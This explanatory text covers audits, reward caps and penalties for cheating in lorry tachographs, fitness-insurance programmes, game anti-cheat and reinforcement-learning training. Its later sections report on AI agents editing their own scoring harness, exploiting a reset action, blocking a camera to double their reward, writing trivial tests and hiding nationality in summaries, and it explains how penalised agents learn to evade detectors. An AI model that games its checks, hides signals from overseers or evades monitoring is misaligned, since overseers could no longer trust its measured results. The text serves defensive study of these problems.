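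Human review of a game replay is only partly independent of the software's check, because both use the same recorded data. The reviewer may still notice a player tracking opponents through a wall, which the software missed. At an in-person tournament, the organisers can supply the computer and a referee can watch the player's hands, which makes an adapter hard to hide. Virtual cycling organisers can similarly check a rider's body weight directly, which two power meters can't do. Organisers of leading races have asked riders to film themselves on a scale, but a supervised weigh-in would be a stronger check because the rider owns the scale in the film. Game companies and insurers rarely publish hit rates comparable to those of the road authorities.

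### How often an audit has to happen

Suppose a cheat gains *g* if nobody audits the case and loses *L* if somebody does. With audit probability *p*, the average result of cheating is

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*.

This is negative, and cheating stops paying, when

*p* > *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*).

For a gain of 200 and a loss of 1,800, the audit threshold is 200 ÷ 2,000, or 10% of cases. If the loss were only 200, like the £200 the British driver paid, half of all cases would need an audit.

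The formula holds only if every audit of a cheat exposes the tampering. If an audit exposes it with probability *d*, *p* × *d* has to exceed the threshold, so an inspector who misses half of all magnets has to check 20% of cases instead of 10%.

For European lorries, where inspectors check 4.7% of working days, the formula shows that deterring a driver who gains €200 from a day's tampering takes a loss of more than about €4,050 for that day, even if every check exposes it. The Danish fine works out at about €900 per trip, which would deter only drivers who gain less than about €45 from each trip. The calculation leaves out the risk that drivers and companies will lose their licences, and some people obey the rules whatever their chance of being caught.

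### The same sum for a learning agent

A trial-and-error agent has no licence to lose. Suppose a fake earns 1 point unless an audit exposes it, in which case it earns 0. An honest attempt succeeds, and earns 1 point, with probability *q*. If the audit probability is *a*, a fake earns 1 − *a* on average and an honest attempt earns *q*, so honest work pays better only when

*a* > 1 − *q*.

A robot that succeeds in 30% of its honest attempts therefore needs audits in more than 70% of cases. The required audit rate is highest early in training, when *q* is small, and falls as the robot improves.

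Designers can lower the threshold by giving an exposed fake a negative reward. If it costs *c* points, the condition becomes

*a* > (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + *c*).

The driver's formula also applies here. The agent gains 1 − *q* by faking instead of working honestly, and loses *q* + *c* when an audit exposes the fake.

| Reward for an exposed fake | Audits needed if *q* = 0.3 | Audits needed if *q* = 0.6 |
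|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% |
| −1 | 35% | 20% |
| −6 | 10% | about 6% |

An agent that learns only from its rewards has to receive a penalty before the penalty can affect it. Auditing one attempt in a thousand with a penalty of 700 points could therefore work in theory but fail in training. In a run of 5,040 attempts like those of Luo and colleagues, an agent that fakes 1% of the time produces about 50 fakes. At that audit rate, the chance that none of the 50 is audited is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. Training would then reward every fake and make faking more frequent. With audits on 10% of attempts, about five of the 50 would bring a penalty.

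A huge penalty can also disrupt training, because one reward of −700 can outweigh everything else the agent learned in that round. Some training methods avoid this by raising any reward below −1 to −1, which would return the required audit rate to 35%.

Another option is to ignore the sensors and reward only successes confirmed by an audit, at 1 ÷ *a* points each, where *a* is the fraction of attempts audited. If 10% of attempts are audited, each confirmed success earns 10 points and everything else earns nothing. Honest work that succeeds with probability *q* still earns *q* points on average, and a fake never earns anything. But the rewards become much noisier. For *q* = 0.3, their variance rises from 0.21 to 2.91, so estimating the value of a behaviour to the same precision takes about 14 times as many attempts.

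### Choosing cases at random or by suspicion

Game theorists have studied inspection games since the 1960s, when the problem was how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. If nobody cheats, the inspector can save money by staying at home, and if the inspector stays at home, cheating pays. In the simplest version, the two sides balance when the inspector audits with probability *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*) and the share of people who cheat is

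cost of an audit ÷ saving from catching a cheat.

If an audit costs €50 and catching a cheat saves €1,000, the cheating rate is 5%. A larger fine doesn't change this rate; it only lets the inspector audit less often.

An inspector can do better by committing to audit slightly more often than the threshold, because no one then gains by cheating. That commitment is hard to keep after a year of audits that find nothing. The designers of an AI system can write the audit rate into the training program, though they may also be tempted to cut it after a month without detected tampering.

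Inspectors usually have clues about which cases to check, although the simplest game treats all cases alike. Suppose 50 lorries in 1,000 are cheating and officers have time for 100 inspections. If they choose lorries at random, they would catch about 5 cheats. If a radio scan flags 200 lorries, including 40 of the cheats, inspecting a random 100 of those would catch about 20.

The other 10 cheats, whom the scan doesn't flag, now face no audits, so fines can't deter them. These drivers are likely to have the best tampering devices, because the scan relies on data from the tachograph itself. Other drivers can buy the same devices, and training an AI system likewise favours tampering that the detector misses.

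Some inspections therefore have to be random, and these alone have to meet the deterrence condition for tricks that the scan misses. With a gain of 200 and a loss of 1,800, that would take all 100 inspections. If the loss were 9,800, the threshold would fall to 2%, so 20 random inspections would be enough, leaving 80 for suspects.

Random checks also show how common cheating is. DVSA (2024) explains that its normal checks target likely offenders, so their results don't represent lorries as a whole, and it runs a separate random survey to get results that do. The agency acknowledges doubt about whether examiners can really pick vehicles at random, even in that survey. The European regulation also allows random stops, whatever the radio reply contains.

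### Auditing agents that rewrite their own tests

In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, the simulator's own record served as an independent check on a vulnerable evaluator. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) applies this idea to software agents that try to improve themselves. Each agent runs inside a harness, the code that gives the model its tasks and tools, scores the results and decides which version to keep. The agent edits this code in every round. An edit can make the agent better at its tasks, but it can also replace the measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0 before the score is saved.

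To test possible auditors on edits whose status they knew, the researchers took real edits from three self-improving systems and had an AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert pairs of extra edits. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke a rule. An auditor then saw the whole change and had to find the lines that tampered with the harness.

| Auditor | Tampering found | Harmless inserted edits flagged | Cost of the test |
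|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Small model trained for the job | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The small model found most of the tampering by flagging almost everything. Luna missed a quarter of the tampering, but it cost about a thirtieth as much as Sol, so it could read every change. The researchers used Luna on the published records of five real systems, where it flagged at least one problem in 18% to 85% of rounds, depending on the system.

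These percentages count flags, not confirmed tampering, although the researchers inspected a sample by hand. Luna's false positive rate of 6.3% applies to a single edit, and one round can contain many. If a round had ten harmless edits and Luna judged each independently, it would wrongly flag at least one in 48% of rounds. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers designed their harmless edits to resemble tampering and most real edits don't. Still, false alarms could account for much of the lowest rates in the study, though it is harder for them to explain the highest.

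Wang and colleagues also traced how long the flagged edits lasted. In two systems that ran for 80 to 100 rounds, some edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent. The best agents contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits in one system and 5.2 in the other. Early audits are therefore more useful than late ones, because every later version can inherit any edit that an early audit misses.

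The agents had finished their work before Luna read it, so they had not been trained to write edits that Luna would overlook. Luna also read the code without running it. The closest equivalent to opening a carton would be running each new version in a clean copy of the original harness to see whether its score held up.

### An unannounced audit of the warehouse robot

In simulation, the designers can audit every attempt with almost no effort, because the simulator tracks where each parcel is. On the real shelf, a person has to check the parcel's location. If each check takes three minutes, auditing 70% of 5,040 attempts would take 176 hours. If the penalty is 6 points and the robot succeeds in at least 30% of its honest attempts, auditing just over 10% would be enough, and would take about 25 hours.

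The robot shouldn't get any warning of an audit. If a person walks into the aisle beforehand, or the lights come on, the robot could learn to shelve honestly only when that happens. So a program on a separate network should choose at random which cases to audit, after the system has recorded the points and the robot has left the aisle. The robot also shouldn't be able to return to the shelf before the auditor has finished.

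The auditor should choose from the list of points rather than from the parcels on the shelf. Opening random cartons will expose the ones filled with bricks but not a double count, because the parcel that earned two points is genuine. For each point chosen, the auditor finds the parcel that supposedly earned it, opens the carton and marks it as used. If a second point leads to the same parcel, or to an empty space, the robot received a point it did not earn.

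If the robot also loses points for dropping parcels, the auditor has to look under the shelves for damaged cartons and check whether the system recorded each fall. Checking only entries picked from the list would miss hidden drops, because they have no entries.

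## Limits on what a false reading can earn

An audit of one shift in ten leaves the other nine unchecked. Designers can still limit the damage in those nine, even if no one detects the tampering, with an incentive cap, which is an upper limit on what a reading can earn. Suppose a warehouse robot gets one point per parcel, up to 90 points a shift. If it shelves 80 parcels while its sensors record 100, it gains 10 false points instead of 20. It would still gain only 10 if it forged a million log entries.

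### Point limits and maximum discounts

Vitality's step bands in Britain stop at 12,500 steps, which earn 8 points. Vitality also limits members to 8 activity points a day and 40 a week, and normally awards points for only one tracked activity a day. A dog that logs 13,000 steps a day reaches the weekly limit on the fifth day. A cheating member may need only two days of the dog's steps, because Vitality offers two rewards to members who earn 12 points in a week, with a £5 or £10 gift card among the options, according to its *Your clients can enjoy rewards for staying active*. Further points can still be valuable because they affect the next year's premium, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5704802*, a decision on a complaint about missing points.

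The Canadian insurer Manulife runs a similar programme with a yearly limit on points from physical activity. Its *FAQs* list 10 points for 5,000 steps in a day, 20 for 10,000 and 30 for 15,000, up to 6,000 points a year. A member needs 3,500 points for a 2% premium saving, 7,000 for 5% and 10,000 for 10%. Someone who faked 15,000 steps every day would reach the limit after 200 days and earn only the 2% saving, instead of collecting 10,950 points and the full 10%. The limit doesn't apply to Manulife's weekly rewards, so that person could keep collecting those all year.

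Manulife gives a different reason for the limit, saying it encourages members to try other healthy activities. It handles false information separately, by checking what members send and cancelling points or memberships. In the United States, John Hancock's *Compare benefits of Vitality PLUS and Vitality GO* advertises premium savings of up to 25%, and the company caps points from workouts and athletic events at 7,000 a year. Limits like these also make an insurer's costs more predictable, though none of these companies gives that as its reason.

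Fraud seems to have played a larger part in South Africa. TechCentral reported in July 2016 that until that January, members of Discovery's programme could easily reach their weekly goals with invented workouts or step counters strapped to pets. Discovery then changed the rules three times within a year. htxt's *Discovery Vitality drops Strava, Runkeeper and MapMyFitness from Active Rewards* (2016) reports that Discovery cut the daily maximum for steps to 100 points and set a minimum heart rate for workouts. A 20-year-old whose heart rate stayed at 139 or below earned nothing for the workout. TechCentral quoted the head of the programme as saying that the changes were meant to motivate "the right health behaviour".

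At 100 points a day, a week of false steps earned 700 points. That met the goal of 300 that Discovery gave members after its April changes, but not the highest goal, which it set at 900 in August.

The limits also hurt honest athletes. After April, a training ride of two hours or more earned a cyclist 300 points instead of 600. In August, Discovery restored the 600 points for endurance athletes who applied and could show that they entered races or recorded vigorous workouts of at least 90 minutes. A low cap often needs an exception like this, which must also be protected against cheating.

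Motor insurers can limit their losses from false readings by capping the discount. If the premium is £1,000 and the maximum discount is 30%, a driver who leaves the phone that tracks their driving in a careful relative's car can save at most £300. But the cap limits only the lost premium. If the insurer also uses the driving score to decide whose policy to renew, a false score can keep a dangerous driver insured, and that driver's crashes could cost far more than £300.

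### How much a cheat will falsify

Suppose an insurer pays *b* for each reported unit, and adding *m* false units costs the cheat *cm*²/2 in time and trouble. The cost rises faster than the number of units because, for example, an arm gets tired. The cheat's gain is

*bm* − *cm*²/2.

The cheat keeps adding units until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens at

*m* = *b* ÷ *c*.

The insurer pays *b* × *m*, or *b*²/*c*, for these false units. Halving the rate therefore halves the number of false units and cuts the loss to a quarter.

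A cap matters most when falsification is easy. The table shows a member who really walks 5,000 steps, first with no cap and then with a cap at 12,500. The unit is 1,000 steps. A *c* of 5p might describe someone who shakes a phone by hand, and a *c* of 0.1p someone who attaches it to a power tool.

| Rate per 1,000 steps | *c* | False steps, no cap | Loss, no cap | False steps, capped | Loss, capped |
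|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | 5p | 2,000 | 20p | 2,000 | 20p |
| 5p | 5p | 1,000 | 5p | 1,000 | 5p |
| 10p | 0.1p | 100,000 | £10 | 7,500 | 75p |
| 5p | 0.1p | 50,000 | £2.50 | 7,500 | 37.5p |

The person shaking the phone by hand never reaches the cap. The one with the power tool goes straight to it at either rate.

Step bands work differently because a member who cheats either reaches the next band or gains nothing. If the next band pays *P*, members gain by faking any shortfall smaller than √(2*P*/*c*). With *P* at 40p and *c* at 5p, they fake up to 4,000 steps. With *c* at 0.1p, they would fake up to about 28,000, so even a member who took no steps would reach the top band.

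Economists have studied how to design contracts when one side can falsify the result at a cost. Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, analysed the case where only that side sees the true outcome. A contract can prevent falsification entirely if the payment rises more slowly than the cost of falsifying, but a payment that flat serves the contract's purpose less well. Keith Crocker and John Morgan (1998), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, applied the idea to insurance claims. In their model, the best policy tolerates some exaggeration, overpays small losses and underpays large ones.

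The same trade-off appears in the step example. Suppose each real unit is worth *v* to the insurer, and that *e* units of honest effort cost the member *ke*²/2, so the member supplies *b*/*k* of them. The insurer's benefit, after paying for true and false units, is

*vb*/*k* − *b*²/*k* − *b*²/*c*,

and the rate that makes this as large as possible is

*b* = *v* ÷ (2 × (1 + *k*/*c*)).

If nobody can fake steps, the best rate is half of *v*. If faking a step takes as much effort as walking it, the best rate is a quarter of *v*, and if faking takes a tenth as much effort, it is 1/22 of *v*. The best rate approaches zero as *c* does, so an insurer whose members can fake steps without effort would do best not to pay for steps at all.

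### Why a lower rate doesn't deter an agent

Lowering the rate works on people because they weigh the payment against drawbacks that the insurer doesn't set, such as a tired arm. An agent that learns only from its reward has no such drawbacks to weigh unless the designers include them in the reward. If the designers cut the reward from 1 point per parcel to 0.1, every behaviour earns a tenth as much, and the one that earned the most still does.

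A cap does change the comparison, because it lowers only the highest readings. In the earlier training example, double counts rose from 1% to 92% of the robot's attempts in five rounds. If the designers had capped the reward at one point per attempt, the robot would have shelved a parcel in 94% of attempts after five rounds and double-counted a parcel in about 5%.

The cap works only if honest work reaches it as reliably as cheating does. Suppose the robot can either try to shelve a parcel, which succeeds 30% of the time, or shelve a light carton with a brick inside, which always succeeds. With the cap in place, honest attempts earn 0.3 points on average and cartons with bricks earn 1. The designers would have to lower the cap only for cartons with bricks, but the readings don't show which cartons those are.

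Speed matters too. Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ for every unit of time the agent has to wait. If honest work reaches the cap with probability *q* after a time *T*, and cheating reaches it with probability *r* after a time *U*, honest work pays at least as well when

*q* × γ^*T* ≥ *r* × γ^*U*.

A robot that gets a bonus for reaching 80 parcels might earn it in 400 minutes by working honestly, or in 40 by tampering with its sensor. Even if both methods always succeed, a discount factor (γ) of 0.999 per minute reduces the bonus to 0.67 of its undiscounted value for honest work and 0.96 for tampering.

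### Capped rewards and a reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a cap protects a learning agent in simulation. The agent had 640 moves to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earned up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions. A second reward was meant to help it learn. The agent had three "needs", for new views, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew slowly, and fell when the agent did the matching thing. If *D* is the sum of the squares of the three needs, the second reward at each step was

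*D* before the step − *D* after it.

Over an episode, these differences add up to the first *D* minus the last, because the values in between cancel. Since *D* starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't fall below zero, no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from this reward.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using this action at the start earned the whole 0.75 at once. The agent still had reason to do the task, because the best solutions were worth at least 1.46 points in total, about twice the most it could earn in a failed episode. The ideal plan was to use the action once or twice and also reach the goal.

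| Rewards available | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Goal only | 11 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Goal and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Reset costs 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 |
| Reset costs 0.1 per press | 20 of 20 |
| Reset costs 1 per press | 20 of 20 |

Across four settings, agents with the free reset learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. A capped reward that the agent could trigger itself was therefore worse than no extra reward, even though the cap made giving up on the goal irrational.

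The agents acted almost at random rather than pressing the button obsessively, and in two of the four settings they pressed it less often than random choice would. They reached the key in most episodes (73–92%) but rarely opened the door (14–17%). Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments didn't test, is that random behaviour already collects most of the capped reward. An agent choosing at random among seven actions presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps the needs near zero. The constant small rewards for pressing may then have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

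The penalty's effect is consistent with agents falsifying a reading only when they gain more than they lose. In a simplified version of the task, the best plan stops using the reset once the penalty for a press exceeds about 0.011 points, and the agents recovered at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 runs to succeed at 0.1. But penalizing a press requires detecting it, and the warehouse designers would likewise have to detect a robot leaning on the scale before they could penalize it. They could instead penalize every second of arm movement, but that would discourage slow honest work as well as slow tricks.

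Testing many candidate rewards may not produce a safer one. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used 1,560 training runs to search for a useful set of needs, then tested the winner on new runs. Without a reset action, agents trained with it learned the key-and-door task in 20 of 20 runs. With a free reset, they learned it in 4 of 20, but earned an average of 0.637 from their needs, just under the cap of 0.640. The search had selected for rewards that helped agents learn, but it had not tested whether they resisted a reset, because none was available during the search. Metoyer recommends including expected exploits in the search, much as Ghosh includes scripted cheats in a release test.

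Both studies used one learning algorithm on small grid tasks, with the reset always one move away. A real robot might need a long series of movements to tamper, which would make it more likely to learn the honest task. Still, the studies show that designers can't judge a cap only by what a perfect planner would do, because the agent has to learn the honest task first.

### Choosing at random among good actions

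The cap can also apply to how hard the agent pursues a high reading. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, picks at random from the high-scoring actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. It starts with a trusted set of actions, such as the ways human operators would move the robot arm. It then ranks them by observed reward, keeps the top share *q*, and chooses among those in proportion to how common each was in the trusted set.

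This limits how often tampering can occur:

chance of tampering ≤ chance of tampering in the trusted behaviour ÷ *q*.

If operators accidentally fool a sensor once in 1,000 attempts and *q* is 10%, the robot does so at most once in 100. The limit holds however much the false reading earns. The clumsy robot's first attempts show how the choice of *q* affects the result:

| Share kept | Counted twice | Shelved | Dropped |
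|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Top 21% | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Top 50% | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| All | 1% | 20% | 79% |

Keeping the top 21% works very well here, but the designers could choose that figure only if they already knew how common each behaviour was. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *MONA*, arguing that both the share and the starting behaviour are hard to set. They discuss quantilisation only as an alternative to their own method and do not test it.

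The trusted behaviour also has to stay fixed. If the designers kept the top 21%, trained the robot to imitate the result and repeated the process, double counts would rise from 1% to 5%, then to 23%, then to 100%. The limit also weakens over a series of choices. Keeping the top 10% at each of ten steps multiplies the original chance of tampering by up to 10 at every step, or 10 billion in all, so the limit no longer guarantees anything. The designers could rank whole shifts instead of single movements, but they would then need many trusted shifts to choose from.

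### MONA and the blocked camera

Some tampering takes preparation. A robot that knocks a camera askew gets no immediate reward, but it can then pass off the parcels it fakes as real more easily. Ordinary training can reinforce the knock because it led to higher rewards later. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", those later rewards don't reinforce the earlier action.

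An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest

reward now + expected rewards later.

A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest

reward now + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without observing the action's results. The agent can still learn the early steps of a long task, but only if the overseer considers them useful in advance.

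Farquhar and colleagues tested this on sensor tampering in a simulated task called Camera Dropbox. The agent moves around a 16-square grid and should push one of two boxes into a hole in one corner. A camera pointed along the bottom row towards the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, the episode continues after the other goes in, and the agent can push both into the hole. The camera still accurately records the box in front of it, so this is a staged input.

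| Behaviour | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push one box into the hole | 1 | 1 |
| Block the camera, then push in both | 2 | 0 |

Each step also subtracts 0.01 points. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the total deduction can't exceed 0.5 points, and blocking the camera always gives the higher observed reward if the agent finishes in time.

Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and the dishonest one 15. An ordinary agent compares totals of 0.94 and 1.85 and blocks the camera. A MONA agent compares single steps, adding each step's reward to an approval equal to the total a perfectly behaved agent could earn from the next position. A step towards the hole leaves 5 honest steps, so it earns −0.01 plus 0.95, or 0.94. If a step towards blocking the camera adds two steps to the honest route, it earns −0.01 plus 0.93, or 0.92. The calculation leaves out the point for the second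 box, so the agent heads for the hole.

In the experiment, the fully short-sighted MONA agent learned to push in one box. As Farquhar and colleagues let agents take more future steps into account, more of them blocked the camera. MONA training also removed this behavior from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead before they learned to do it.

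The approval in this test was unusually good because the researchers calculated it from the true reward, which the warehouse designers don't have. The researchers also tried adding random errors to it. In the example above, the right and wrong steps differ by only 0.02 points, so even small errors can hide the difference. With large errors, a fully short-sighted agent often failed at the task, and agents had to look further ahead to do well. There was usually still a range in which an agent looked far enough ahead to finish the task but not far enough to discover the trick.

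Two further experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and no sensors. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote the program, and was rewarded for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times and a wrong program that passed it. With MONA, it earned a lower observed reward but wrote programs that did better on separate tests.

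In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary under ordinary training, but not under MONA. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the hidden signal returned. An overseer who waits for the result before approving an action can therefore bring back the problem that MONA is meant to solve.

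### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can't learn a strategy that looks useless to its overseer in advance, even if the strategy is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing AI AlphaGo that expert players first took for a mistake but that later proved brilliant. In theory, MONA does at least as well as imitating an expert if the overseer's approval accurately measures how well that expert would do next, and it can be optimal if the approval is perfect. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

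MONA also does not prevent tampering that earns reward in a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written a program that just listed the expected answers. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer, because the overseer's approval is part of its reward.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when the approval is imperfect. Heath first confirmed the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA, using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. By the end of ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath didn't retrain those agents at full length, so this confirms what the released data contains but doesn't independently replicate the result.

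Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two small models that learned from examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The difference between their predictions became the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of cases.

That result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the tests used a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything is also unlikely to complete a trick that involves blocking a camera and moving two boxes. Longer training might make the agent competent or teach it to cheat.

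### Setting the warehouse limits

The best caps for the warehouse are ones that honest work can reach but never exceed. If every label carries its own number, the scoring program can award at most one point per number. This removes the gain from passing the same parcel across the scale twice, without lowering an honest robot's score. The designers can also cap the points for a shift at the number of parcels that arrived in the aisle. If 140 arrived, a robot that invents the double sweep can still earn all 140 points, whereas a cap based on last month's average of 80 would give it no reason to use the faster method. The robot can still reach the cap by using bricks instead of parcels, and this will be faster than honest work while the robot is clumsy.

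To use MONA, the designers would have to decide what counts as a step. If a step is a whole attempt at shelving a parcel, MONA does nothing to discourage leaning on the scale, because that happens within the step. If a step is one second of movement, the robot gains nothing from moving the camera at 9 a.m. unless the overseer approves, but it can still gain from a movement that immediately falsifies the scale's reading. A supervisor can't judge every second of a shift, so another model would have to supply most of the approval.

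That model might reject the double sweep. In the first second, the robot seems to be pushing two parcels away from the gripper, and an overseer who has never seen the sweep finished would probably rate it as clumsy. The designers could show the overseer the whole movement in a simulator and explain why it works. They shouldn't approve it just because the points went up, since blocking the camera would also raise the points.

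## What to do with a detected case

When a detector or an audit flags a case, a company can correct the record, withhold the reward, impose a penalty, exclude the cheater, or stay silent for a time. A visible response can help a cheater work out what the detector looks for, and some responses will harm honest people.

### Corrected records and withheld rewards

The mildest response is to correct the record, as Strava does when it lets users crop a car journey out of a ride. Game companies can also correct the records of players who were cheated. Riot Games' *VALORANT Patch Notes 10.05* introduced refunds of ranking points that players of its shooting game Valorant had lost to a confirmed cheat in the previous week. Players must finish another ranked match to collect the refund, and Riot caps the total refund for each part of the season.

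Under the rules of the South African rewards programme Momentum Multiply (2025), the company can invalidate a member's activity scores and will reinstate them if the member provides satisfactory proof. An honest member may find it difficult to provide that proof if their phone made the only record of a walk.

A motor insurer can withdraw a telematics discount without deciding whether anyone cheated. *DRN-5836833*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms in Britain, concerns a teenage driver whose telematics device failed twice. Nobody accused him of tampering. The insurer, Admiral, offered free repairs but required an engineer's visit within 14 days. When the family missed an email and the deadline passed, Admiral removed the discount and charged another £467.54 on a policy costing about £1,800. The ombudsman found this fair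 because the customer had received a lower price in return for driving data.

### What an insurer needs before it cancels

Cancelling the policy is much harsher, and two decisions about the insurer Haven show how much evidence cancellation requires. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5753505*, a customer's device normally connected to between 5 and 12 satellites, but the number dropped to zero in late August 2024. Haven suspected a jammer and cancelled the policy in October without first asking the customer about it.

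The ombudsman upheld the customer's complaint. Haven's terms classed unauthorised interference as fraud, but they also entitled customers to a new device if the old one was faulty. A fault or another gadget in the car could have explained the missing signal, and the customer's driving score of 92% gave him little reason to hide his journeys. Haven had to refund the cost of his replacement insurance and transport, with interest, and pay him £350 for the distress.

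The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5125267* describes similar data from another customer's car. The car travelled long distances without reporting a position, while the device kept sending other readings. This time, Haven raised its concerns with the customer and sent an engineer, who found the device working. Haven monitored the data for several days after that, and the gaps continued. The ombudsman let the cancellation stand, but said that the data and a specialist's report would not have been enough without the inspection. The inspection made a faulty device less likely, but it could not prove who or what was blocking the signal.

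Better diagnostics can narrow the possible causes before anyone makes an accusation. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5161347*, Admiral explains that its device can distinguish a lost satellite signal, which a tunnel can cause, from a power cut and from someone unplugging it.

A wrongly cancelled insurance policy can affect a driver for decades. Auto Express' *Black box car insurance slammed as malfunctions and complaints rise* says that British drivers have to declare a cancelled policy for as long as they drive, while insurers ask about speeding convictions only from the last five years. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Telematics (black box) vehicle insurance*, the ombudsman may tell an insurer to remove the record of an unfair cancellation, refund its fees and pay any extra cost of new cover.

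It is hard to say how often this happens. *FOS reports telematics complaints* (Feldberg, 2018) gives 600 to 700 complaints to the ombudsman in a year when more than a million policies used telematics, or at most 7 per 10,000 policies. The figure covers complaints of every kind, including those about driving scores, and leaves out people who never complained to the ombudsman, so it isn't a false positive rate.

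### Why game companies delay bans

Anti-cheat engineers often detect a cheat immediately and ban the account later. Riot's data engineer Chavez explains in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that instant bans would let cheat developers test Riot's detectors. They could change one part of the software, open a new account and see whether Riot banned it. After enough attempts, they would know what had triggered the bans. With a delay, they learn very little when an account survives its first few matches, because Riot may already have detected the cheat.

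Riot Games' */dev*, written before Vanguard came to the strategy game League of Legends, describes how the company blocks a cheating method outright where it can. If an obvious block would reveal too much about the defence, the company records the cheat silently and acts later.

PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap before banning them* describes how Valve, which makes the game Dota 2, went further by adding a section of data that the game would never read during normal play. Cheat software did read it, and Valve banned more than 40,000 accounts at once. Reading the data was unusually good evidence of cheating, because an honest player's game would not have read it.

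Delaying a ban hurts other players. Another Riot engineer, mirageofpenguins, reports in */dev* that cheaters in League of Legends now play fewer than 10 games before a ban, down from more than 45, and that the remaining delay is mostly deliberate. Each team has five players, so a cheater who plays eight more games faces 40 opponents. Refunds like those in Valorant can undo part of the damage, but they cover only the previous week, so a longer delay would leave some losses in place.

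The same engineer says that less than 0.01% of Vanguard's bans in League of Legends were false positives, which would be fewer than 18 of the 175,000 accounts banned for cheating there. Riot reversed these bans in less than 72 hours on average. The false positive rate counts only bans that Riot reversed, so it leaves out any innocent player whose appeal failed.

It also leaves out stolen accounts, where the detector correctly finds a cheat but the ban falls on the account's owner. Chavez says that Riot eventually reverses 4% of Valorant's cheating bans for this reason. If that rate held for all 3.6 million accounts it had banned in four years, about 144,000 bans would be reversed.

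People can appeal more easily when they know what they are accused of. Valve's *Anti-cheat and Game Bans* tells developers to warn players that an anti-cheat system exists and to explain any ban clearly inside the game. A company can explain a ban without revealing its methods by naming the offence and keeping the detector's evidence for its own reviewers.

### Drop the attempt, lower its reward or only measure

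When a detector flags tampering in a training episode, the designers can drop the episode, so that the agent learns nothing from it, or give it a low reward. Alternatively, they can keep the detector out of training and use it only to measure how often the agent tampers.

Many training methods make a behaviour more or less frequent according to how far its reward lies above or below the average. Suppose the average is 0.3 points, a fake earns 1 point, and a detector flags nine fakes out of ten. The effect on faking, measured in points above or below the average, is then:

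| Treatment of flagged fakes | Effect of nine flagged fakes | Effect of one missed fake | Total | Advantage of a missed fake over a flagged one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure only | +6.3 | +0.7 | +7.0 | 0 |
| Drop the attempt | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reward of 0 | −2.7 | +0.7 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward of −1 | −11.7 | +0.7 | −11.0 | 2.0 |

Dropping flagged attempts slows the growth of faking to a tenth of its former speed, while giving them a low reward makes faking decline. However, the last column shows that a heavier penalty also gives the agent more to gain from fakes that the detector misses. The penalty trains the agent to evade the detector if the agent can easily learn which fakes those are and honest work doesn't bring a higher reward; otherwise, it trains the agent to be honest.

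An agent that receives the detector's verdict after every attempt can learn which kinds of tampering go undetected, just as a developer of video game cheats can learn what triggers a ban if every ban is instant.

Measuring without intervening avoids this problem and keeps the detector's figures more trustworthy, but faking spreads as fast as it would without a detector. The designers therefore have to act on the measurement in another way, such as stopping the run and repairing the sensor. They can also use one detector for training and another for measurement, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

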